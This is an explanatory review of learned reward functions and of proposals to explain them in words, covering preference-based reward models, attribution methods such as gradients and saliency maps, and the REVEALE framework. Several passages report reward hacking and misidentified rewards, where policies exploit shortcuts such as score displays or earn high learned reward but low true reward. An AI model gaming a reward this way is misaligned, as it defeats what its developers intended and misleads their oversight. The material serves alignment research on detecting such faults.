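# Explaining Learned Reward Functions in Natural Language for Value Alignment

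## Learned reward functions and the proposal to explain them in words

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a state, an action or a response. In reinforcement learning, the reward function scores what an AI system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions or responses, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a rule anyone can read. For many real tasks nobody knows how to write the rule down, so developers train a neural network to learn it from human behaviour or human judgements. People can use this network to score any input, but they cannot tell from its parameters what earns a high score. That is a problem for value alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend, because training on the wrong reward can make a system very good at doing something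 people don't want. One proposed remedy is to have a large language model describe the learned reward in ordinary sentences, which people can then compare with what they want.

### Learning a reward from people

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward function as a function R(s, a, s′) that gives a real number to each step from state s, through action a, to state s′. A policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions. The return of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t (counting from 0) multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one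 with the highest expected return. The setting is usually simpler for a chatbot, where the reward function gives one score to a response to a prompt.

One way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from demonstrations. The algorithm assumes the demonstrator acts well, or nearly so, and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is a good choice. This method needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and there may be no such person for a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.

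People can often judge a behavior more easily than they can perform it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers trained one neural network to predict the choices and used its predictions as the reward for training a second network, the policy.

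To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A clip's r is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model predicts that a person will pick A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Christiano and colleagues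 compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Totals of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

The same formula is now standard for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the canonical way to build a reward model, here a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The network is trained on pairs of responses in which a judge chose one and rejected the other. Robotics still uses the method too. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators compare two drives by an autonomous vehicle and pick the more ethically appropriate one. Some training uses no learned reward. A program can check a numerical answer against the correct one or run code against its tests, and as *LLMs as High-Dimensional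 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes, this involves neither a reward model nor human preference data. The rule in such a check can be inspected directly, but a learned reward model's rule is difficult to inspect because it is stored in the weights of a network.

### Why the data leave the reward ambiguous

A network can fit every demonstration or comparison it was given and still learn the wrong reward. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian walking two dogs. In the training data, the driver always stops for people crossing with dogs, and no dog appears alone. They list four rewards that fit these data: one ignores dogs, one favours stopping for pedestrians with dogs, one favours stopping for pedestrians or dogs, and one favours stopping for any object,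 including leaves and plastic bags. The people who trained the car want the third, but nothing in the data favours it over the other three.

This simplified example, made up for illustration, shows where the rewards differ. Let h be 1 when a human is in the road and 0 otherwise, and define d the same way for a dog. Then "stop for both together" is hd, and "stop for either" is h + d − hd. The formulas give different values when only the human or only the dog is in the road.

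| In the road | h | d | Both together: hd | Either: h + d − hd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human with dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas agree whenever h equals d. If the data hold only empty roads and people with dogs, both rewards fit perfectly, and a car that learned hd has no reason to brake for a stray dog. (Taken literally, hd also fails for a person walking alone. A few such people in the data would rule it out, but the reward that ignores dogs would survive and would have the same trouble with the stray.)

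Collecting more data from the same kinds of situation eventually stops improving a learned reward function. Mahmud and colleagues trained reward functions on 2 to 2,048 trajectories (recorded courses of behaviour) in small simulated domains and measured how well the functions ranked new ones. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for simple weighted-sum rewards and beyond 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra trajectories contained no new kinds of situation.

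Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues prove results about what different kinds of data can and cannot determine. In their framework, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding 10 to the score of every response is harmless because it doesn't change which response is best. Confusing "both" with "either" is harmless in a town where dogs never walk alone, but dangerous in a town where they do. People therefore need to check situations outside the training data, where they also have the least information.

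Large reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models for language and reported that they performed almost equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. A reward model also depends on the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The Llama-based ones leaned towards words of agency (roughly, getting things done) and the Gemma-based ones towards words of communion (roughly, closeness to others). More preference data shrank the gap, but in one pair of models it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimising a misidentified reward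 tends to drive the policy away from the situations on which the reward was trained and into ones where it earns high learned reward but low true reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why ChatGPT began to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI staff compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI does not describe how it built this reward signal, so the case may not involve a reward model trained on human preferences. But it shows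 that a leading developer can train on a reward for months without knowing one of the more obvious things it favours.

### Why explain the reward and not only the policy

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons for examining the reward directly instead of studying what the trained system does. First, when a trained policy misbehaves, an observer cannot easily tell whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to learn from a good reward. Second, it is better to find a bad reward before training a policy on it, and certainly before releasing the policy.

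Michaud and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument, that rewards may be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict where they will end up. The destination is also much easier to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen, since human objectives should stay about as complex as they are while policies grow more complex as systems become more capable. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reach a similar view in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They reason that if judging an outcome is easier than producing it, a reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than a policy.

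Both arguments are expectations rather than measurements, and they fit what people want better than what a network has learned. The goal "get to the airport" is simple, but a network may learn a complicated mix of partial cues in its place. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write out by hand. For language models, the gap in size has also mostly disappeared, because the reward model is usually a language model with its output layer changed to give one number. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) calls such models "large black boxes". The simplicity argument seems strongest for robots and games with a handful of relevant features, and much weaker for a network that has to score an answer to any question a person might type.

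Knowing the reward is also not enough to predict what the policy will do. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant leaves the behaviour unchanged, whereas a small change, such as swapping the scores of the best and second-best states, can alter it a great deal. A policy can also learn something other than what it was rewarded for. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents rewarded for getting the coin could learn to run to the right instead. Explaining that reward as "get the coin" would be perfectly accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the agent.

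### The proposal and its three claims

In this proposal, a language model called the explainer receives information about a target reward, which is the reward function or reward model that somebody wants to understand. This information might be responses with their scores, or numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed (the usual output of gradient methods). The explainer then describes the reward in words. For the car, it might write, "Stopping earns reward when a person and a dog are both in the road. A dog alone makes no difference." A safety engineer with no training in machine learning could object to the second sentence at once.

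Two related lines of work use the same components for other purposes. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train language models to explain an agent's decisions, and so its policy rather than its reward function. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) concerns the reverse process, in which people describe the behaviour they want and a language model turns the description into reward code.

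The proposal to explain rewards in words predates the language models that now write the explanations. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that natural language might suit abstract, high-level concepts much better than visual techniques. A heat map can mark the pixels of a dog, for example, but it is hard to imagine one that marks condescension. They also warned that a reward model's internal representations might not match short phrases at all. Developers would probably have to train the model to make them match, and do so "without producing rationalizations", meaning reasons that sound respectable but were not the actual ones. The warning also applies to a separate explainer model. Its training text contains many reasons why people stop for dogs, and it might give those reasons regardless of what the target reward computes.

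LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, also makes a philosophical case for language, arguing that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He compares alignment to a car owner's dependence on a mechanic, who knows things the owner doesn't and can exploit that. He argues that such problems come mainly from unequal information, so solving them requires a way to pass information, and complex cases require one as rich as language. His argument allows for simple cases that don't need language, such as a reward built from four weighted features, which four numbers describe completely. Even if the argument succeeds for complex cases, it shows only that language is necessary, not that it is sufficient, since a mechanic can still lie to the owner.

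The proposal depends on three claims that each need their own evidence: that the sentences describe the reward function accurately, that people understand them, and that understanding them helps people find misalignment.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the target reward computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They note that when a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written ones, its text will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. A plausible but false explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge relies on a program's convincing but false reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who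 already understood the model would not need one. With a reward function, one can at least alter an input and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Faithfulness will be a matter of degree, because a few sentences about a large network have to leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

Comprehensibility is how well people can use an explanation to say what the reward favours or to predict its scores. Even a true explanation can mislead. "The car is rewarded for stopping for pedestrians and dogs" is true of hd if "and" means "together", but many readers would take it to cover a dog alone and so miss the ambiguity that the explanation was meant to expose. Researchers saw early that comprehensibility needs its own measurements. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*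 (2021) considers a robot that infers a person's reward and explains its current guess to them, and notes that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive way to assess whether people understand such explanations. The paper covers only linear rewards, which are weighted sums and should be the easiest to understand.

The case for explaining learned reward functions rests on the claim that explanations help people detect misalignment, and authors have often stated this as an aim. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) sets out to help people understand learned rewards "so that they can detect misalignments with their own values". *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) states the hope that its work will make misalignment more transparent. To detect misalignment, a reader needs more than a true explanation they can understand.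 They also have to know what they want in the case at hand, and the explanation has to mention the part of the reward that is wrong. "Rewards playful, nerdy answers" would probably have been a true and easily understood description of OpenAI's signal, but it would not have led anyone to the goblins.

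## What gradients and saliency maps show about a reward

Before language models could write explanations, researchers usually explained a neural network's output by assigning each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its contribution. Attributions are the main alternative to describing a reward in words, but an explainer can also base its description on them, in which case any errors in the attributions can carry over into the description.

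### How attribution methods work

Let φ(s) = (φ₁, …, φₙ) be the features that describe a state s. One feature might be 1 when a dog is in the road and 0 otherwise. The gradient explanation of a reward R at s is the list of partial derivatives ∂R/∂φᵢ. Each is the rate at which the reward changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay the same. Its sign shows whether increasing the feature raises (positive) or lowers (negative) the reward. A saliency map keeps only the absolute values |∂R/∂φᵢ|, so it shows how strongly the reward responds to each feature but not in which direction. For images, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the map as a heat map over the picture.

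Other methods make larger changes to the input. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when each patch of an image is blurred in turn. LIME generates states close to s, scores them with the reward function, fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores and reports the weights. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the reward when the features are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

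These methods are easiest to understand for a linear reward, which is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

For a linear reward w·φ, the derivative with respect to φᵢ is wᵢ in every state, so the gradient is w, which describes the reward completely. LIME recovers the same weights. The saliency map is |w|, which omits their signs. With n features, up to 2ⁿ different rewards can therefore share one map (1,024 for ten features). If the map shows 3 for reaching a goal and 2 for stepping in lava, four rewards fit it, including one that rewards the agent for doing both.

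### The self-driving car again

When features interact, the gradient changes from state to state. In the example of the self-driving car, with h for a human in the road and d for a dog, the intended reward is "stop for either", h + d − hd, but "stop for both together", hd, fits the data equally well. The partial derivatives are:

- for hd: ∂R/∂h = d and ∂R/∂d = h
- for h + d − hd: ∂R/∂h = 1 − d and ∂R/∂d = 1 − h

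Every occupied road in the training data has h = d = 1. At that point, the gradient of hd is (1, 1) and the gradient of the correct reward is (0, 0). A tester who wants the car to stop for dogs would probably approve hd, which is wrong, and reject the correct reward because dogs appear to have no effect on it.

Both gradients are correct. With a person already in the road, the "either" reward is 1, and removing the dog leaves it at 1. Under hd, removing the dog lowers the reward from 1 to 0. The fact that the tester needs is in the number for the human, though few people would look there for a fact about dogs. Under hd that number is 1, which means that removing the human, and so leaving the dog alone, lowers the reward to 0.

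In this case, averaging over several states still gives the right reward and the wrong one the same explanation. Under hd, a dog adds 0 to an empty road and 1 to a road with a human in it, so its Shapley value is ½. Under "either", it adds 1 to an empty road and 0 to a road with a human in it, which also averages to ½. LIME also gives ½ for both rewards if it weights the four possible roads equally.

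Adding a third feature, hd, does help. It is 1 only when a human and a dog are in the road together. Both rewards then become weighted sums of the features, so each reward's gradient is the same in every state.

| Explanation at h = d = 1 | Both together: hd | Either: h + d − hd |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for h, d | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values for h, d | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| LIME for h, d, four roads weighted equally | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
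| Gradient for h, d, hd | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Saliency map for h, d, hd | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The 0 for d in the wrong reward now shows that a dog on its own has no effect on the reward. Mahmud and colleagues included a combined human-and-dog feature when they turned the example into an experiment. A follow-up by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), illustrates what a tester might see for the wrong reward: 0.25 for pedestrians, 0.5 for pedestrians and dogs together, 0.1 for objects, and a low 0.15 for dogs, which is the warning sign.

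Somebody has to suspect that the combination matters before adding the extra feature, and 20 basic features already have 190 possible pairs. Adding the feature also gives the correct reward a weight of −1 for people with dogs. That weight only cancels the double counting of the human and the dog, but a tester could easily mistake it for a penalty on stopping for dog walkers.

### Rewards that relied on the wrong thing

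In 2020, Michaud and colleagues used gradients, occlusion maps and hand-made inputs to study learned reward functions. They knew of no earlier work that had applied neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. Each of their networks learned to predict the environment's true reward from recordings of an expert policy, which is easier than the usual task of learning from human comparisons. Noisy human data therefore cannot explain the odd rules that some of the networks learned.

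In one environment, an agent moves across an 11-by-11 greyscale grid to a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward took two images as input, the state before a move (s) and the state after it (s′). The true rule needs both, because s shows where the goal is and s′ shows whether the agent now covers it. But the gradient was much larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. This shortcut works in the training data because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

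They tested the guess on images that the environment would never produce. The network's output was close to 1 when there was no goal block, where the right answer is 0, and close to 0 when the agent was on one of two goal blocks, where the right answer is 1. Both results fit the guess. But the guessed rule gives only 0 or 1, and the output was negative when there were many goal blocks, so the guess was still a simplification.

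They also trained reward networks on two Atari games and examined them with occlusion maps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most consistently important region was the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward from changes in the score's pixels. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help predict the reward. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for the same kind of fault in image classifiers, giving the example of a classifier that relies on a label printed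 at the bottom of the image instead of the object in it.

Saliency maps worked well here because both faults would be hard to find from scores alone, since the learned gridworld reward closely matched the true one in its training environment. But the maps only showed which pixels mattered, and people had to work out the rule. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test those hypotheses.

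### Guesses that nobody tests

Researchers often don't test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

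Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using versions of Atari games that let them change the game's state and not only its pixels. In Breakout, agents are popularly thought to learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps do highlight the area around the tunnel. If this explanation were right, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the pattern changed when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, so it depended on the tunnel's position as well as the tunnel itself.

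In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the score's saliency hardly changed, and the changes in performance and saliency correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27). They also found no substantial relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although watching the maps had given them the impression that there was one. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation.

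These experiments concern trained agents, so they don't directly show how often people misread a map of a reward function. But one objection from this work applies equally to rewards. Blurring part of a screen creates an image that the game could never produce, and a network's output for such an image may not mean much.

More recent work on agents has not overturned this view. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as primarily exploratory and identifies only two studies that moved towards analysing them quantitatively. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a check on whether perturbation-based maps depend on what the network has learned. All the methods showed some dependence, but Noise Sensitivity showed little.

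### Different rewards that train the same policy

An explanation can also describe a reward correctly but mislead readers about how the trained system will behave. Michaud and colleagues moved their learned gridworld reward to a new environment with goals in both corners. The true reward there is 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere, but the learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on the two rewards still had almost identical returns, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one.

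The Seaquest reward was also more useful than its occlusion map suggested. With the score display removed, a policy trained on this reward had a true return of 540, which is 58% of the 934 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. The Breakout reward depended on the ball, as one would hope, but the policy trained on it without the score display had a return of 90.1, or 35% of the 258.5 achieved with the true reward. Percentages from different games are only loosely comparable, but these are not evidence that the reward with the more sensible map trained the better policy.

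Some differences between rewards provably make no difference to the best policy. The standard example is potential shaping, a result from 1999 that Michaud and colleagues cite. Choose any function Φ that gives a number (the potential) to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Over a run of steps the added terms cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The policy cannot change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

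In a made-up case, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when a car's dashboard light is on and 0 when it is off. Switching the light on earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each later step with the light on earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Discounted back to the moment of switching on, these losses total 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Switching the light on therefore gains the car nothing overall, but a gradient explanation would give the light a large number, and the sentence "the car earns a large reward for switching on the dashboard light" would be true.

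The same freedom exists in a simpler form for a chatbot's reward model that scores one response at a time. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt is harmless, and the constant can differ from one prompt to the next.

Michaud and colleagues therefore call their methods conservative, because the methods pick up major differences together with many irrelevant ones. But whether an odd-looking rule is harmless depends on the environment in which the policy will train. Their paper describes a possible environment with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained there on the learned gridworld reward would go straight to that object and earn none of the true reward.

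### REVEALE: correcting a reward through its attributions

Mahmud and colleagues used attributions to correct a reward as well as to inspect it. Their framework, REVEALE, starts from pairs of trajectories in which one ranks above the other, and works as follows:

1. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate reward is, given the rankings, and selects the most probable one.
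2. A tester picks a state from the training data and sends the query "explain the reward at state s". The system returns the value of the reward there and an attribution for each feature.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct attributions or compares the rejected explanation with that of another plausible reward and ranks the better one higher.
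4. The algorithm rules out every reward whose attributions conflict with the feedback and returns to step 2 with the most probable of those left. It stops when a reward passes every test.

With D for the ranked trajectories and C for the feedback on explanations, the update is

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

P(D | R) is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to trajectories. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if R violates any of the feedback and the same constant for every other R. That calculation takes a lot of compute for neural networks, so their training loss instead includes a penalty for attributions that differ from the approved ones.

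This method is attractive because every test uses a state from the training data. The tester doesn't have to show the car a dog on its own, or even think of that case, as long as they notice that the number for dogs is too low.

Four propositions support the method, and all but the first concern only linear rewards. They also assume that the trajectory rankings and the tester's feedback contain no mistakes.

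The first is a consistency result. If the algorithm treats the rankings as certain, it gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with the rankings or with the feedback on explanations. The second is that a single correct gradient explanation removes all ambiguity, because the gradient of a linear reward is w. But giving that explanation means writing out the reward, and a tester who could do that would not need to learn it from data.

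According to the third proposition, each ranking of a pair of gradient explanations rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so k rankings leave 1/2ᵏ of them. Removing 99% of the ambiguity therefore takes log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6, or seven, rankings. The proof assumes that the explanations are random vectors, which Mahmud and colleagues note may not hold in practice. When a reward has many weights, removing 99% of the ambiguity can still leave a wide plausible range for each weight. Halving the range of each of 100 weights leaves 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the original volume, which takes 100 rankings if each ranking halves the volume.

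The fourth proposition is the sign problem from the start of this section. One correct saliency map can leave as many as 2ⁿ rewards.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the framework in five small simulated domains, each with training data that could mislead the learned reward. In WaterWorld, the water is always in the same place, so the reward can depend on the location instead of the water. DogWalk is the car example. LavaLand has no lava during training. In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good phone reception also tend to have bad accident records. In CoinRush, coins and enemies each have a fixed colour during training, but the colours change in the test. For the three domains with linear rewards, they used 128 ranked trajectories and 64 ranked pairs of explanations. For AVNav and CoinRush, where the reward is a neural network, they used 1,024 trajectories and 256 pairs. The table shows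 the average true reward that the resulting policies earned in test environments when the feedback consisted of rankings.

| Domain | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | LIME | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
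| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the policy close to the best possible result in every domain except AVNav, where the worst result was −4.7 with gradients and −24.0 without explanations. Saliency maps did as well as gradients in WaterWorld, where it was enough to know which feature mattered. In DogWalk they did much worse than no explanations at all. Mahmud and colleagues report that the maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether their effect was positive or negative. Feedback based on such maps can push the algorithm towards a reward that gives dogs a large weight with the wrong sign.

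*REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), a workshop version of the study, found a result similar to the DogWalk one when the car's state was described without the combined human-and-dog feature. The policy earned −13.50 with saliency maps and −6.10 with no explanations.

It is very unlikely that people gave any of this feedback. Neither version of the study reports participants, although the workshop paper twice refers to "human-generated explanations". The final version averages its results over 60 random seeds, each with its own dataset. At 64 rankings in each of three domains and 256 in each of two, gradients alone required 42,240 rankings, which a program that knew the true reward could supply in moments. The experiments therefore show that correct feedback on attributions contains enough information to repair these rewards, but not that people could give it. The −1 for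 people with dogs in the correct reward is a reason to doubt that they could.

### Attribution for language reward models

The input features of a language reward model are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) defines the score of each token in a response as its Shapley value. Calculating this exactly requires the reward for every subset of the tokens, and the number of subsets doubles with each added token. In practice, the method uses Owen values, a related quantity for which the number of operations grows only with the square of the response's length. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) instead measures each token's marginal effect against a padding token, a filler that almost never appears inside a response.

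Both papers use the numbers to give the policy more detailed rewards during training, not to help a person inspect the reward model. Anyone who used them for inspection would face the same problem as the car's tester. If a reward model penalises a response only when it contains both flattery and a factual error, a Shapley calculation splits the penalty between the two faults, just as it would if either one alone triggered the same penalty.

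*IR$^3$* (2026) explains rewards using larger units than tokens. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break another network's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of those features. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without doing what people want, the method looks for those that contribute more than usual on examples of hacking. It doesn't simply pick the largest contributions, because features such as helpfulness contribute a lot everywhere. The sign of each contribution shows whether the feature raises or lowers the reward, but somebody still has to work out what the feature represents.

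Even an exact breakdown of a reward model's score may not show how the score would change if one part changed. In the single-author preprint *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided the scores of two reward models into contributions from 64 internal components. He then swapped each component's activity on a preferred response for its activity on a rejected one and measured the change in score. The components that contributed most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In one example, the last layer's main component contributed 5.60 points but had almost no effect when swapped, while swapping the corresponding component of the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

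The evidence is limited to three pairs of responses per model. Some of the mismatch is expected, because a swap in the first layer affects everything after it. The attributions are also to parts of the network, not to words in the response. Still, an explainer that received only the contributions would have described the wrong components as decisive.

### Which of these faults words could repair

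A heat map doesn't name what it highlights. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, class saliency maps among the methods for developers and experts, and argue that explanations for other users must use high-level terms. In the gridworld, Michaud and colleagues could test the sentence "the reward is high when no goal block is visible", but not the map itself. They had to write that sentence themselves, and it describes an absence, which is hard to mark on a picture. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) plan to move to natural-language explanations, which they say are more comprehensible and intuitive for users.

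An explanation in words can also give the direction of an effect, as in "a worse accident record lowers the reward", but only if the explainer is given the sign of the gradient. With only a saliency map, the explainer would have to guess, and it would probably guess that lava lowers the reward. Most readers hope to hear that, and it would hide the fault in a reward that favours lava.

Locality is harder to fix. At h = d = 1, an explainer could turn the gradient of hd into "if the person left, stopping for the dog would earn nothing", which makes the important fact easy to notice. But a general statement about dogs needs evidence from other states, which a single gradient doesn't provide. An explainer could fairly read the correct reward's gradient of (0, 0) as the false statement "dogs do not affect the reward".

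An explanation in words can't recover a distinction that is missing from the numbers it is based on. If the human and the dog each get ½ under both rewards, an explainer has to describe the two rewards the same way, unless it can also score a road with only a dog in it. A large number also isn't enough to determine whether a feature will change the policy or cancel out like the dashboard light. Translating a map into a sentence doesn't test whether the sentence is true. The 40 explanations that Atrey and colleagues collected were already sentences written by people, and they still needed testing.

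## Naming features and turning attributions into sentences

The most direct way to explain a reward function in words has five steps. A person chooses the features that describe a situation and names them. A program computes an attribution for each feature, or finds two trajectories that the target reward scores differently. A language model turns the result into a sentence, and a person checks the sentence against the target reward's scores. A mistake at any step can make the sentence false.

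### The car's numbers in two sentences

The self-driving car shows how much can go wrong in the writing alone. Add a feature o to the car's state, which is 1 when a harmless object such as a leaf is in the road. The reward that people want is still h + d − hd, so o has a weight of 0, and the attributions for human, dog, human-with-dog and harmless object are (1, 1, −1, 0). An explainer that took the numbers one at a time might write:

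"The car earns reward for stopping for people and for dogs, loses reward for stopping for people with dogs, and ignores harmless objects."

Each part of the sentence matches the sign of a number, but the −1, which only cancels double counting, has become a penalty for stopping for dog walkers. A better sentence is:

"Stopping earns 1 if a person, a dog or both are in the road, and 0 if the road is empty or holds only a harmless object."

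| In the road | Features (h, d, hd, o) | Reward | What the first sentence implies | What the second sentence implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | Reward | 1 |
| Dog alone | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | Reward | 1 |
| Human with dog | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Penalty | 1 |
| Leaf | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | No effect | 0 |

The first sentence gives the sign of every weight but omits the fact that the features change together. Anyone who can score the third road will catch the mistake. The second sentence describes every road correctly but omits the weights, which matter if the features mean something slightly different. Suppose hd is 1 only when the dog is on a lead. A person and an unrelated stray dog would then earn 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A reader with the weights and the definitions could work that out, but a reader of the second sentence would expect 1. The explainer also can't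 write the second sentence from the four numbers alone, because they don't show when hd is 1.

### Where the names come from

The car's features came with understandable names, but a robot's camera produces pixels, and the state of a simulated robot arm can be a list of 97 positions and angles. A sentence about the 61st number on that list would not help a reader. One source of better names is a language abstraction, which describes the situation using a smaller set of named, human-level features that a language model helps to choose.

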